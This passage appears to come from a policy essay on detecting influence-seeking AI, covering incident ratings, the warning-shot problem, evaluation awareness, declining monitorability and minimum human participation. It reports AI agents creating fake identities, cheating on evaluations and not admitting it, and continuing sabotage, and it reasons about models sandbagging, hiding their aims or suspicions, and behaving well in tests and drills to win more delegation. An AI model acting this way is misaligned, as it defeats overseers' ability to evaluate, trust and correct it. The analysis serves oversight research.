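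All seven indicators have reportedly already appeared, so seeing one again is weak evidence that the transition is near. Some also have harmless forms. In a computer game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, an AI agent learned to run to the right, and it ignored the coin when researchers moved it. The agent was pursuing an unintended goal, but it was not seeking influence.

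In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology rated three groups of incidents at Level 2, including the fake identities that Mythos 5 created during the UK AI Security Institute's tests. The rating seems low by the institute's own definitions. Level 3 includes cases where two or more indicators appear in the same system, and Level 4 includes those where at least three converge. The institute had found resource acquisition, deception and manipulation together in the Mythos 5 case. It may have chosen the lower level because the incidents were still isolated and happened during evaluations. A government that planned to act automatically at Level 3 would need a scale that left less room for judgment.

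The institute also thought the agents were focused on their tasks and had no broader goal. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* similarly says that agents don't need an agenda of their own to cause damage. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that models admitted their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time, but that the UK AI Security Institute doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone. So the number of incidents could rise a lot without any increase in influence-seeking. A better sign would be the share of incidents in which a model gained something useless for its task.

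### The warning-shot problem

Christiano notes in *What failure looks like* that a society that successfully stops small failures may never get a medium-sized warning shot. Without one, the society might not pay for precautions against many systems failing together, because the size of that risk is hard to establish.

Suppose a country has 100 small automation failures a year, and one in fifty grows into a failure serious enough to make people demand costly precautions. That gives the country two serious warnings a year. If engineers then learn to contain 95% of the small failures before they can grow, it will get one serious warning every ten years on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting no serious warning in five years is

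$$e^{-0.5} \approx 61\%$$

The engineers have made the country safer from ordinary accidents. But they may have done nothing about systems that would deliberately stop cooperating during a crisis, because that danger doesn't start as a small failure. Years with few incidents also make it harder to justify paying detectives who have little to do.

The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a good repair of this kind. After its agents acted against real people, the UK institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and changed how it designs them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluations. The institute was right to make these changes, but none of them helps a hospital or a power company work without AI.

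People could still learn from small failures if they studied them as evidence after repairing them. For example, after containing a failure, engineers could ask what would have happened if the staff who contained it had already left. Outages that AI didn't cause can also reveal weak recovery plans. A misaligned system that expects its developer to replace it may defect early and fail, which would be a much clearer warning than another overzealous hacking attempt.

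A patient influence-seeking system wouldn't give early warning by misbehaving openly, because it would be trying to look harmless. Incident counts will fall as developers find and retrain the models that do misbehave openly, but the models that remain could be either trustworthy or careful to hide their aims.

### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness makes a good result less reassuring. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model seeks influence. A well-behaved model passes their test 95% of the time, and an influence-seeking model that doesn't recognize the test passes 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it seeks influence falls to

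$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 2.3\%$$

But if an influence-seeking model recognized the test 90% of the time and always passed when it did, it would pass 92% of the time overall. A pass would then lower the researchers' estimate only from 10% to about 9.7%.

Recent models sometimes recognize tests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models changed their behaviour in some of these cases. A model that suspects a test isn't necessarily hiding anything, since many tests are unrealistic and an honest model might reasonably say so.

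Evaluators also can't easily tell how often models recognize tests. Apollo Research (2026), a company that studies deceptive AI, explains that they rely heavily on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Evaluators can count how often this reasoning mentions a test, but more capable models will probably be better at concealing what they have noticed. If a new model mentioned tests half as often as the last one, the tests might be more realistic, or the model might have stopped writing down its suspicions.

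Kumari reports that Anthropic has said its models may recognize evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and may also better understand how people monitor them. A model could also *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on a test, perhaps to look less dangerous and so face less monitoring. Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities would then be as hard to interpret as good scores on tests of behaviour.

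A result that looks like progress can be ambiguous. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 refused to help with safety research much less often than earlier models did. Anthropic might have fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they suspected a test. Mythos Preview also continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't appear to do so. When results vary this much between models, it is difficult to identify a trend.

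Monitoring a model during real work avoids some of these problems. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), another AI agent often does the checking by reviewing the system's actions and the reasoning it writes. When the institute published its earlier research on the subject, Jordan Taylor, a researcher there, gave the personal view that people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things, sometimes because the systems admitted it. Taylor also warned that oversight might be unusually easy at present.

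The institute's December 2026 paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. This is itself a warning sign, since every other sign from single models depends on monitorability. But less readable reasoning doesn't mean that a model has worse aims, because the model may just be able to do more of the work without writing it down.

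Capabilities are also getting harder to measure, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). One common measure is the length of the tasks that a model can complete, so evaluators need longer tasks as models improve. The UK institute had run into this problem by May, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. In February it had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, but two newer models then substantially exceeded that trend. Its longest cyber task would take a human expert 12 hours, which was too short to show where the best models began to fail.

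In the two-stage scenario, dependence adds the most risk when AI systems are of intermediate capability. If a test shows only that a model can do at least 12 hours of work, a government can't tell whether the model is at the start of that range or already past it.

Outsiders may not see the best evidence. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most convincing. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but anyone using the public version to decide how much time is left has to trust METR's judgment.

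### Minimum human participation

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. These thresholds would apply to the decisive coalitions, so having a person somewhere in the process wouldn't be enough. They also recommend that organizations benchmark reversibility by assessing whether they could restore human decision-making if they were losing it quickly.

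The committee of three people and two AI systems is under human control if it decides by majority vote, because the people can win by themselves. If it requires four votes out of five instead, every decision needs the support of at least two people, but the three people can no longer decide anything without an AI member's vote. They can block new powers for the police system, but they can't shut it down if both AI members object. A threshold should therefore protect people's ability to act as well as their ability to refuse.

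Human participation makes decisions slower and more expensive, so an institution that follows a rule requiring it may lose business to one that doesn't. Participation can also become a formality. Five people who always choose from the AI's shortlist would satisfy almost any threshold for human participation. If a rule required more human reviewers than a hospital could train, the hospital might fill the posts with people who approved everything.

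Keeping the ability to go back to human labor costs money even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a city could provide basic policing without automation using 300 officers, at $100,000 each per year. Keeping them would cost $30 million a year. If there were a 1% chance each year of needing them, the city would spend an average of $3 billion per emergency. That might still be worth paying to avoid weeks without any police, but the mayor would have to defend the expense in the 99 years out of 100 when the officers weren't needed.

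The city could reduce the cost by giving these officers real work. They might run one district without AI, which would keep them in practice and let the city compare that district with the automated ones. But its residents might get slower service and would reasonably ask why their district was chosen. The city could rotate the arrangement between districts, but the officers would then have to move every year.

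Evaluation awareness can also distort drills. An influence-seeking police system that recognized a drill would have a strong reason to hand over its case files promptly and help the officers succeed, because a good result would persuade the city that it was safe to delegate more to the system. A realistic drill would have to begin with the officers locked out of the system, working only from records and equipment that it couldn't reach.
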